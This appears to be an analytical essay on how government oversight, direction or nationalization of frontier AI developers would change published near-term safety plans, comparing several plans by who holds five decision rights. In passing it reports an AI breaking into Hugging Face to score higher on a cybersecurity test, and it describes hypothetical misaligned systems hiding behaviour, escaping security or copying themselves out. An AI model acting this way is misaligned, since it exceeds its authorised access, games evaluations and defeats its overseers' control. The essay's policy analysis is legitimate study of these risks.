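# Government Takeover of Frontier AI Developers and What It Would Change in Near-Term AI Safety Plans

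## Near-term safety plans and the forms of state control

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, reason and operate a computer. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, belong to private investors. Their managers have mostly decided when to train a new model, how to guard it, whom to sell it to and when to hold it back. Many plans for making advanced AI safe within a few years assume this arrangement. But governments have begun to make some of these decisions and may make more, through legal orders, contracts, control of releases, share purchases or outright ownership. The effect on a safety plan depends on which decisions governments take over, and understanding that requires a rough idea of how a developer makes a model.

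### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the work into six stages, though they overlap in practice.

Staff and hired data workers first gather training data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. They can also leave out dangerous knowledge, so that the model is less likely to learn it.

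The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train the model on billions or trillions of examples. The model is a network of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. These strengths are stored as numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. The two safety decisions at this stage are therefore whether to start the training run and how well to guard the weights it produces.

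The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training the developer refines it, partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of and penalising the others. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, happens at this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Somebody has to decide that the results are good enough, and the tests are a weak guide. The report warns of an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in real use, and notes that models have become more likely to distinguish between the two.

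System integration then combines the model with other software, including filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse or write files. The next stage is deployment, either to outside customers or only to the developer's own staff. To reach outside users, the developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can strip the safeguards from them more easily. Monitoring and updates continue for as long as the system is in use.

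The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A government that took over only the release decision would therefore control just one of several layers, and it would act late in the process. The company's own engineers may already have been using the model for some time by then, and internal use is the stage outsiders know least about.

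### A developer using its own powers

Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of these decisions in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key passage, in which Amodei gives two main reasons, better security for the weights and better alignment, and says that no incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic had also paused model launches and let in evaluators with access like an employee's. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This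 last rule limits internal use, which a decision about release would not affect.

Outsiders can do little to verify a delay of this kind. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. That may be true, but the possibility of a whistleblower is a much weaker check than an inspector.

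OpenAI's pause earlier in the year looked less voluntary, although the company still imposed it itself. AI acting on its own had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

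Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A requirement would have to come from someone other than the developer, which gives governments a role.

### Why a nearcast holds most of the world fixed

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability rather than by its effect, and means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A nearcast is a plan or analysis that assumes transformative AI will arrive soon, while the world and AI methods are still much like today's.

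Planning for transformative AI is more manageable if we assume that AI methods and companies stay roughly as they are. A planner can then ask concrete questions, such as what a particular company should test before it runs a particular model, or how long it can safely wait. If the date and methods are unknown, the planner can't say much, because almost any step that helps in one future does harm in another. The assumption fits best if transformative AI arrives early, which is also when preparation matters most, because there would be the least time to react. However, people have an uneven record of reasoning about hypothetical futures, and some part of any nearcast will probably look silly in hindsight.

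Holding the world fixed usually also means assuming that the same people stay in charge, and that assumption is shakier than the one about methods. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* sets out paths that differ on this point. On its "silent" path, AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions have changed little. On its "turbocharged economy" path, AI becomes a much bigger political issue before anyone can build AGI, and governments may struggle to keep up with industry. In at least one respect, 2026 looked more like the turbocharged path, because political action came early. By the end of September, the American president had signed an executive order on frontier models and an accord with six AI companies. A nearcast that takes "today's world" literally now has to include a role for government. A planner can keep the short timescale and the familiar methods and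 vary only who decides.

### Five decision rights

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" can be as misleading as it is informative, and that custody of the models, authority over releases, control of access and the final say matter more than formal seizure. That seems right, but the final say is easier to analyze as separate decisions. Five of them cover most of what a developer has to do under a safety plan. A "decision right" here means the power to make one of these decisions and make it binding.

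- Starting or stopping training. The holder decides whether a run begins, continues or waits; Anthropic used this right for its six-week delay. Forbidding a run and ordering one are different powers, and a government might have either without the other.
- Holding the weights. The holder keeps the file and controls who can copy it. This is probably the hardest right to take back, because nobody can be sure that a copy handed over was the only one. Some developers also train on chips that belong to a specialised provider, so physical possession may already be a little blurred.
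- Setting permitted uses. Companies do this through a usage policy, the contractual limits on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic supported lawful national-security work but drew two red lines, at mass domestic surveillance of Americans and at fully autonomous weapons.
- Approving release, which covers who gets a model as well as when. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software.
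- Inspecting the work: the models, the test results, the security and the internal use. Pre-release access, in which a government tests or uses a model before the public gets it, is one form of this.

The rights depend on one another. An inspector who cannot stop anything can only report, and an official who can stop a run needs inspection access to judge when to do so. A customer with its own copy of the weights can break the usage policy without the developer noticing, which leaves the developer with little recourse beyond a contract claim.

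Amodei, the chief executive of a developer, wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. The first three are means of inspection. A law that enforced the speed limits and pacing would also give the state a say in when training happens and how developers use their models in research. That would transfer part of the first right on the list from developers to the state.

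### Four degrees of state control

State control comes in four degrees, depending on which rights move.

The mildest form of state control is oversight, in which the government gains some power to inspect and the company keeps everything else. American policy in 2026 offers two examples. The June executive order rejected licensing and set up a 30-day voluntary route for developers to give the government pre-release access (The Cairo Review). President Trump had called off a signing event in May over an earlier text, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a September accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Formally, a voluntary scheme gives the government no right of access, only the access a developer permits. In practice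 the distinction may be less clear, because The Cairo Review points to reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access, whatever the law says.

When the state controls releases, it can also approve, delay or restrict a launch. The closest American case so far is the government-directed temporary restriction on Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company under this kind of control still decides what to train, holds the weights, and can use the model internally unless the rules also cover internal use.

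Direction by contract or order is a stronger form of control. The government tells the developer what to build or supply, for whom and on what terms, while shareholders keep the company. A contract relies on money and the dependence that develops around it. An order relies on legal authority, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the American president direct private industry for national defense. How many rights the government gains depends on the wording. A contract for a copy of a model in a secure government facility gives the government custody of that copy, and perhaps control over its uses, but no control over the next training run. A broad wartime order might cover that training run too.

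The last degree of state control is ownership. Its fullest form is total nationalization, in which the state takes ownership and full control of a company or its AI division. Total nationalization is best distinguished from a centralized project, a single government-run or government-directed effort that absorbs or replaces the competing developers, because such a project could also run on contracts with private firms. People often picture the two as the same thing and usually compare it to the Manhattan Project.

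Soft nationalization commonly means that the state gains control step by step, through rules, contracts and orders, while ownership stays private. Whether oversight alone counts is partly a matter of taste, but including it stretches the term considerably, since banks admit inspectors and nobody calls them nationalized. One catalogue of the US government's options lists thirteen sets of policy levers, but four degrees of control are enough to show who holds each right.

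| | Start or stop training | Hold the weights | Set permitted uses | Approve release | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Company | Company | Company | Company | State and company |
| Control of releases | Company | Company | Mostly company | State | State and company |
| Direction by contract or order | State, as far as the terms reach | Either or both | State, for the work it directs | Often state | State and company |
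| Ownership: total nationalization | State | State | State | State | State |
| Ownership: small stake, no special terms | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |

The two rows for ownership have nothing in common, so ownership is a poor measure of control. A government can hold most of the control that matters without owning a share if it requires its approval for every large training run, keeps a guarded copy of the weights, specifies permitted uses in its contracts, licenses each release and posts inspectors in the building. The Cairo Review expects the United States to move toward something like the regime for defense contractors, with private ownership, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It makes a similar point about China, where the state could tighten licensing, steer computing power and issue administrative instructions long before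 it needed to expropriate anyone.

Shares give a government control only through the votes and terms attached to them. A government that bought 5% of a developer's ordinary shares, with no board seat or veto, would receive a share of any profits and could vote at shareholders' meetings, but it could not delay a training run. Similarly, ordinary investors have been able to buy Anthropic's shares since they began trading on the stock market in November 2026, but owning them brings no decision rights. A majority shareholder can replace the board and, through it, gain control of all five rights. A single "golden" share with a veto over releases would give a government more say than a large passive stake.

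This also means the degrees need not arrive in order. The Cairo Review forecasts a staged escalation in the United States, from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, with hard nationalization a serious option only if those fail or a crisis comes, but the definitions don't require that sequence. The same analysis notes that Trump showed interest in early June 2026 in public stakes in the leading developers, and that his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. The government could acquire shares in the developers long before it controls them, or without ever controlling them.

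Anyone whose plan depends on a developer doing a particular thing at a particular time therefore needs to work out how likely each degree of government control is and how it would affect the plan. Anthropic's six-week delay shows how the effects differ by degree. Under oversight, the company could still have chosen to wait, and an official with access could have settled the commenter's doubt about whether the pause was real. With a veto over releases, the government could have delayed the finished model's release further but could not have made the training run start sooner. Under an order with a delivery date, the decision to wait would no longer have been Amodei's, and a plan that relies on the company delaying training would have to name the official who can grant the delay.

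## What published safety plans assume about who is in charge

A safety plan that relies on a delay needs someone with the power to grant it. Most published plans leave that power with a company and don't discuss the choice. The researchers Cheng and Katzke complain that planners lack a working model of government. Checking the plans against the five decision rights shows that many include governments as partners, regulators, customers or recipients of reports, but hardly any consider a government giving a developer an order the developer would rather refuse.

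### Magma and the agency that watches it

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential series of nearcasts in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of them, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, follows a fictional company called Magma, which has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. Magma trains its systems by trial and error, with people approving or disapproving of their work on a wide range of tasks. Karnofsky assumes for the exercise that the straightforward version of this training produces systems that would try to overpower humanity. Punishing the bad behavior people notice would only teach the systems to hide it.

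Magma therefore faces two risks, which Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is that a powerful system Magma deploys may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers never intended. Inaction risk is that someone less careful may deploy a similar system while Magma holds back. Karnofsky assumes Magma has six months to two years to take special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

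Most of the plan concerns how Magma spends that time. Its staff try to avoid rewarding a system for fooling them, for instance by breaking a long piece of AI-written code into parts small enough to judge. They train the systems on unusual situations, look for security holes that a misaligned system could escape through, and have AI systems check one another's reasoning. They also keep testing whether these measures work. If the tests suggest a serious danger, Magma takes the evidence to others and tries to persuade them that all AI development should slow down, because it controls only its own models.

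In Karnofsky's plan, a government becomes involved once Magma has an AI system it trusts. Magma could use the system to patch software, speed up alignment research or help countries monitor one another. Magma could also use it to help enforce rules on AI, if the company can "partner with some appropriate government or multilateral governance mechanism". Magma chooses the partner and judges whether it is appropriate.

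The series adds a second invented actor, an international AI agency called IAIA, named after the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA. Karnofsky leaves its powers open. It might be a private nonprofit that visits companies with their permission, or a treaty-backed body that can shut down a dangerous project. In either case, its main tool is informal legitimacy. It has attracted excellent people, and governments follow its recommendations by default.

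The weak version of the agency leaves Magma in control of nearly everything and inspects only what Magma agrees to show. The strong version can inspect without Magma's permission, require a system to pass alignment tests and stop a project that takes too few precautions. It could also restrict sales into dangerous settings. All of these powers push Magma toward caution, and neither version takes possession of Magma's weights, picks the tasks its models must perform or tells the company to train faster.

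As a last resort, the agency might also recommend that national governments suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, with cyberattacks or the threat of military force if necessary. Karnofsky worries that a clumsy approach to a government could backfire and persuade it to deploy advanced AI before its rivals do. This is the closest the series comes to discussing a government takeover. He suggests building good relationships with officials beforehand, which is sensible but doesn't help Magma's managers once the officials have decided to race.

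He acknowledges that he simplifies by assuming Magma and the agency are both well-meaning and that each believes this of the other. He notes that if relations were worse, Magma might have to rely on steps that do not need the agency's cooperation. Magma could take those steps only while it was still able to act alone.

### Where the time to wait comes from

Everything Magma does depends on the window of six months to two years, which Karnofsky explains only in terms of competitors. Magma may be well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or its closest rivals may be about as cautious as it is. On this account, the company can delay for as long as its lead over less careful rivals lasts or as long as its managers are willing to wait, whichever is shorter. A government with power over training adds a third limit, the time it will allow. If a developer has a twelve-month lead and its managers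 would wait nine months, a two-month government deadline leaves it only two. A government may also be able to hold rivals back, which would make the lead matter less.

The leads reported in 2026 are much shorter than Magma's. Amodei writes in his November essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic's six-week delay used up nearly half of a typical lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

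Anthropic could do this because nobody with power over it objected. Its shareholders apparently didn't mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, having dipped below their $83 IPO price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, but the rise counts somewhat against the idea that investors punish any delay.

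The strategy behind the delay also assumes that private companies are in charge. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes the others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that after a few such messages the other companies take much more interest in it. This requires several employers competing for the same people. A centralized project would leave researchers in that country with one main employer and no competing company to tell.

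Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop training if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can keep this promise only while it has the right to stop. If the government ordered it to continue, its managers could protest, resign or go to court, but the training run might go ahead anyway.

Amodei does give the state a role. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an earlier essay, published in September, argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Its plan has three steps: companies admit embedded evaluators; democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI; and the United States seeks coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has taken the first step, the only one it could take by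 itself.

The proposed speed limit on AI improving AI shows why the rest of the plan needs a government. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The longer wait is about equal to the gap between American rivals, so a company that adopted it alone could lose its lead. If every company had to wait, their order would change much less.

In Amodei's plan, the government is a regulator that sets minimum standards. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that federal law should be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability for harm. All five of Amodei's principles restrain developers, and none limits what a government may demand of them.

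Critics of the essay mostly want the state to do more. Mowshowitz doubts the underlying premise that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. His plan, which no single company could carry out, is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

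### What the companies' own documents cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that links dangerous model abilities to the safeguards they require. For example, the company commits to adding stronger protections before going further if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

The safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 keep decisions inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body decides. Anthropic commits to notifying the US government when a model needs more than its basic level of protection, and Google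 DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. None of the three plans has a procedure for a government order to release a model, put it to a particular use or halt work on it.

The gap matters less for an order to halt than for the other two orders. These frameworks set conditions for going ahead but never require it, so a company can obey an order to stop without breaking its own rules. If it is ordered to release a model that has not met the conditions, or to supply it for a use the company has ruled out, it must either disobey the order or violate its framework. Companies would need to add only a sentence stating which takes precedence and who inside the company decides. That sentence may be missing partly because it would be awkward to publish.

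Google DeepMind's longer safety plan of April 2025 sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from how many people and organisations interact, with no single one at fault). It concentrates on technical measures against misuse and misalignment. A technical plan can reasonably leave out who owns the laboratory, as long as its steps would still be possible under a different owner.

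*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the Google plan for resting on a series of conditions. It lists eight and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is not met. Even if each condition had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be only about 43%. The post acknowledges that at least one condition can be met in several ways, so the real odds may be somewhat better. Google's continued control over its own models could be added as a ninth condition, which would lower the 43% further.

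*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes that companies publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require plans to cover a list of possible futures. One example it gives for the list is takeoff speed, roughly how fast AI progress accelerates. A change in who gives the orders would fit on the list just as well. The author wrote the original version soon after April 2025 and a year later was no longer sure how well it described the companies' plans.

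### Plans that begin from politics

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a different approach in 2025. He sorted plans against misalignment by how much will there is to act on it:

- Plan A is for a world with a strong international agreement, which removes most of the racing and allows a long slowdown.
- Plan B is for a world in which the US government treats extra lead time for American developers as a top security priority.
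- Plan C assumes little help from government but a leading company willing to spend much of its lead on safety.
- Plan D assumes a leading company that does not take the problem very seriously, and a small group of concerned staff who do what they can.

Politics decides which plan applies here, so the charge that the state is missing doesn't hold. Oddly, though, government involvement on Greenblatt's scale shrinks as concern and the will to act shrink. None of the plans covers a government that takes firm control of development and then hurries. That case would combine the state power of Plan B with something like the haste of Plan D, and the staff in Plan D would be working for officials.

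The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts the state near the centre of its later work. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post by a contributor, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the linchpin of the project's AI 2040 plan. In the plan's story, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over events while the race continues. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed within a jurisdiction. It notes that AI 2040 places international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but suggests that in reality it may be good to start at home.

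The group expects governments to matter, but it wrote its technical advice for a company's engineers and assumed governments would mostly stay away. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft on what a responsible frontier developer should do in a Plan C world, where government gives little help. It includes many notes on how decisions should change if events don't go as expected. The source is labelled a very rough draft, so readers shouldn't judge its gaps too harshly.

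In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Such pressure is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Magma can wait for up to two years on its own authority. However, the signatories wanted governments to make a slowdown possible and did not ask to work for a government.

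### A plan with the government in charge

The clearest counterexample is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards extinction as the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. The paper describes four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions under them.

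In one scenario, a US National Project, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, perhaps by merging the developers or backing a favourite, and races to build systems far smarter than human experts. It may hope these systems will give it enough military advantage to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher think the government is likely to pursue something like this and advise strongly against it. Their preferred scenario is to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and eventually use it for a long halt. In a third scenario, countries keep one another's progress slow by threatening sabotage.

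The remaining scenario, which Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch, resembles the world of 2025. Company heads and boards run AI development, while the government may buy models for military use and may require better security. Barnett and Scher describe this as the world "many people implicitly assume will continue", but they find it hard to imagine governments staying back once AI affects national security. Magma's world fits this scenario, and their doubt is a reason not to treat company control as the neutral starting point.

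Several of their questions concern matters that the company plans skip:

- how a national project would absorb other developers, for which they mention Title I of the Defense Production Act as one possible legal route;
- who should lead the project, and how the public could hold it to account;
- which company practices, such as safety teams, model tests and commitments to stop under stated conditions, it should inherit;
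- how its leaders would notice that their strategy had become too dangerous, and who would have the authority to change course.

For the third, they recommend improving the practices now so that better versions carry over. A company's safety staff can do this useful work before anyone knows whether a takeover is coming. For the last, they point out that the people in power might have to give it up, which is a lot to ask.

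The agenda also lists seven ways a national project could fail, including too small an American lead, war, misalignment and an authoritarian seizure of power. It includes two forms of misalignment, one in which alignment is too hard and one in which it is easy but fails because the project rushed. The second is more relevant to who decides, since a project that could wait would avoid it.

However, the agenda is incomplete as a plan. It consists mostly of questions, and its advice about a national project is largely to find a way out of it. An engineer whose laboratory had just come under government direction would find good questions to ask but few instructions.

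### The five rights, plan by plan

Many of the entries for companies in this table are only implied in the plans. The planner writes "we" or "Magma" and describes what the developer does, without considering that someone else might make the decisions.

| Plan | Start or stop training | Hold the weights | Set permitted uses | Approve release | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, weak agency | Magma | Magma | Magma | Magma | Agency, with Magma's permission |
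| Karnofsky, strong agency | Magma, unless the agency stops it | Magma | Magma, within outside rules | Magma, once it meets outside standards | Agency, by right |
| Company frameworks and Google DeepMind's plan, 2025 | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company, with some reports to government |
| Greenblatt, Plans C and D | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Greenblatt, Plans A and B | Governments have a large say | Open | Open | Open | Open |
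| Amodei, November 2026 | Company, within legal limits on pace | Company | Company | Company, after required risk assessments | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
| Barnett and Scher, Light-Touch | Company | Company, perhaps under security rules | Company, with some military contracts | Company | Open |
| Barnett and Scher, US National Project | Government | Government, or a developer it directs | Government | Government | Open |

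The weights column varies least across the plans. Except for the national project, every plan that specifies who holds the weights leaves them with the developer, even where outsiders gain a say over training, release or inspection. Planners worry much more about theft and about AI systems copying themselves out than about a government demanding the weights with a court order. The permitted-uses column is nearly as uniform, although it covers the decisions a military customer would care about most.

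### How far the state is missing

The state appears in the published plans as a source of rules, and it has become more prominent in them since 2025. Most of the plans do not address a government with its own aims, which might order a release, insist on a use or refuse a delay. Barnett and Scher are the clear exception. Karnofsky notes the danger but does not pursue it, and the company frameworks contain no procedure for it.

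There are good reasons to leave out a government takeover. As with any nearcast, holding the world fixed keeps the plan concrete, and Karnofsky intends to relax that assumption later and see what changes. He focuses on a single leading company only for convenience. Political forecasts are also unreliable, and a planner in 2022 who guessed at the details of American policy in 2026 would probably have got most of them wrong. A plan written for a careful company might also work for a careful government with almost no changes.

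The defence works for the parts of a plan that don't depend on who is in charge. Engineers in a government laboratory can break a task into pieces small enough to check, or search a model for hidden goals, much as they would in a private one. The defence works poorly for the time to do this work, custody of the weights and the power to refuse a use, because a change of control can remove all three without any technical change. Karnofsky treats Magma's window as a fact about the market, but under state direction somebody would have to negotiate it, and Magma's managers might not take part.

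## Arguments for and against expecting a takeover

Predicting whether Magma's managers will keep the power to wait requires some idea of what governments will do. Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeovers of AI companies, so most predictions are arguments about how states behave once a technology matters to their security. American writers on the question largely agree that government control will grow, but disagree about whether it will end in one national project.

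### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and presented this as a description of what would happen, whether or not anybody liked it. His argument has five steps:

- AI capabilities keep growing fast enough to shock people every year or so.
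- These shocks, together with a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself, convince scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) is close.
- Officials come to see superintelligence as a decisive weapon, which could make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.
- They decide that private companies can neither protect it from Chinese spies nor be trusted to command it.
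- The government therefore takes charge, whichever party is in power.

The claims about capabilities have held up well. Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's Mythos already outperforms humans on some cybersecurity tasks. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, about 47 times its level in early 2025. The frightening demonstration also happened, when OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese news agency, reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying model behavior in September.

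Aschenbrenner also expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. So far opinion there is split. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned in September that the country was about to lose control completely, while President Trump posted that fears of runaway AI were a hoax. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning. Trump's posts are weaker evidence against the prediction than they seem, because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on officials seeing AI as a decisive weapon, and a president can believe that while dismissing fears of an AI takeover.

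The government project Aschenbrenner predicted has not begun, but the period he gave for it, late 2026 through 2028, has only just started. Meanwhile, Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which adds many owners to satisfy in any merger.

The weakest step in the argument for expecting a takeover is the one from alarm to a government project. Aschenbrenner gives many reasons why a government ought to be in charge, but a good reason for officials to act is weak evidence that they will. He relies mainly on his confidence that they will agree with him. Some of his wording is also dated. He compared private development of superintelligence to letting Uber improvise atomic bombs, and he called the developers startups. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A company that size can afford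 much better security, but it still can't buy the authority to command a weapon.

One of the two comparisons he uses to support the step is Covid. In early 2020, the US government went from paying little attention to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. This is good evidence that the government can act suddenly and on a vast scale, but poor evidence about the form its action takes, because the government mostly spent money and issued orders, while private hospitals and vaccine makers remained privately owned.

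The other comparison, with the atomic bomb, counts against his dates. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. A similar delay after the Hugging Face breach would put the start of an AI project near the end of 2028, though the choice of which event corresponds to Einstein's letter is subjective.

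The project Aschenbrenner had in mind is also less of a nationalization than is often assumed. He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government would form a joint venture, and the developers would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would fund the project, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would pursue civilian uses once the emergency had passed. The project would be centralized but run through contracts, so the state would hold most of the decision rights while private shareholders might keep their shares.

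*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sketches a possible route to a takeover that would not require a change of ownership. The government would use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts and to control the supply of computing power, so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model.

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. In a profile for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (2024), he described himself as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. Such a firm gains when other investors start to believe that AGI is near, but it would have much less to gain from a government takeover of companies in which it held shares.

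### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, made a similar-sounding proposal in the annual report it sent Congress on November 19, 2024. The first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

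The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition sets two different standards, since a system could equal people in every domain without beating the best of them at anything. The stricter standard is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

The recommendation asks Congress for two specific actions:

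- Give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others, with funding to match.
- Direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

Neither action transfers ownership or merges any developers, and the recommendation includes no safety condition. Despite its name, the program amounts to the government directing companies through contracts. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China and a preference for light-touch regulation of AI. The recommendation suited both because it offered companies money and priority and required little that they would object to.

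Congress has not set up the program. An advisory commission risks little by recommending bold things, so the recommendation is better evidence of what some influential people wanted than of what the government will do. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military.

### Why the state might stop short of ownership

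Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke responded to Aschenbrenner in 2024. They agree with him that American companies lead, that advanced AI will shift the balance of power, and that the US government will do a great deal to stay ahead. But they think total nationalization is unlikely. Some of their reasons have held up better than others.

The most obvious obstacle to a takeover is the companies' size. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and Nvidia, which then controlled about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Buying such companies outright is hardly feasible. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are separate, smaller companies, and a government could acquire shares without paying for them. Lichtenberg reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would make the largest AI firms hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. The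 bill may well fail, but the price of these companies would not deter a government willing to try this.

Cheng and Katzke also argue that the big companies have tied their AI divisions closely to the rest of their business. This argument is strong for Google DeepMind and weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, but even an independent developer depends on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals that a new owner would have to untangle. They and The Cairo Review also expect legal trouble over matters such as compensation and intellectual property. Lawsuits would be more likely to slow a takeover than to rule it out, but delay is a serious drawback in an emergency.

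Of the arguments against expecting a takeover, the one from ideology has weakened the most. Cheng and Katzke thought that a government that had favored private competition since the 1980s would need a massive ideological shift to nationalize AI, and would worry about losing the country's lead. But Trump is interested in shares of the leading developers, and Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that his administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies.

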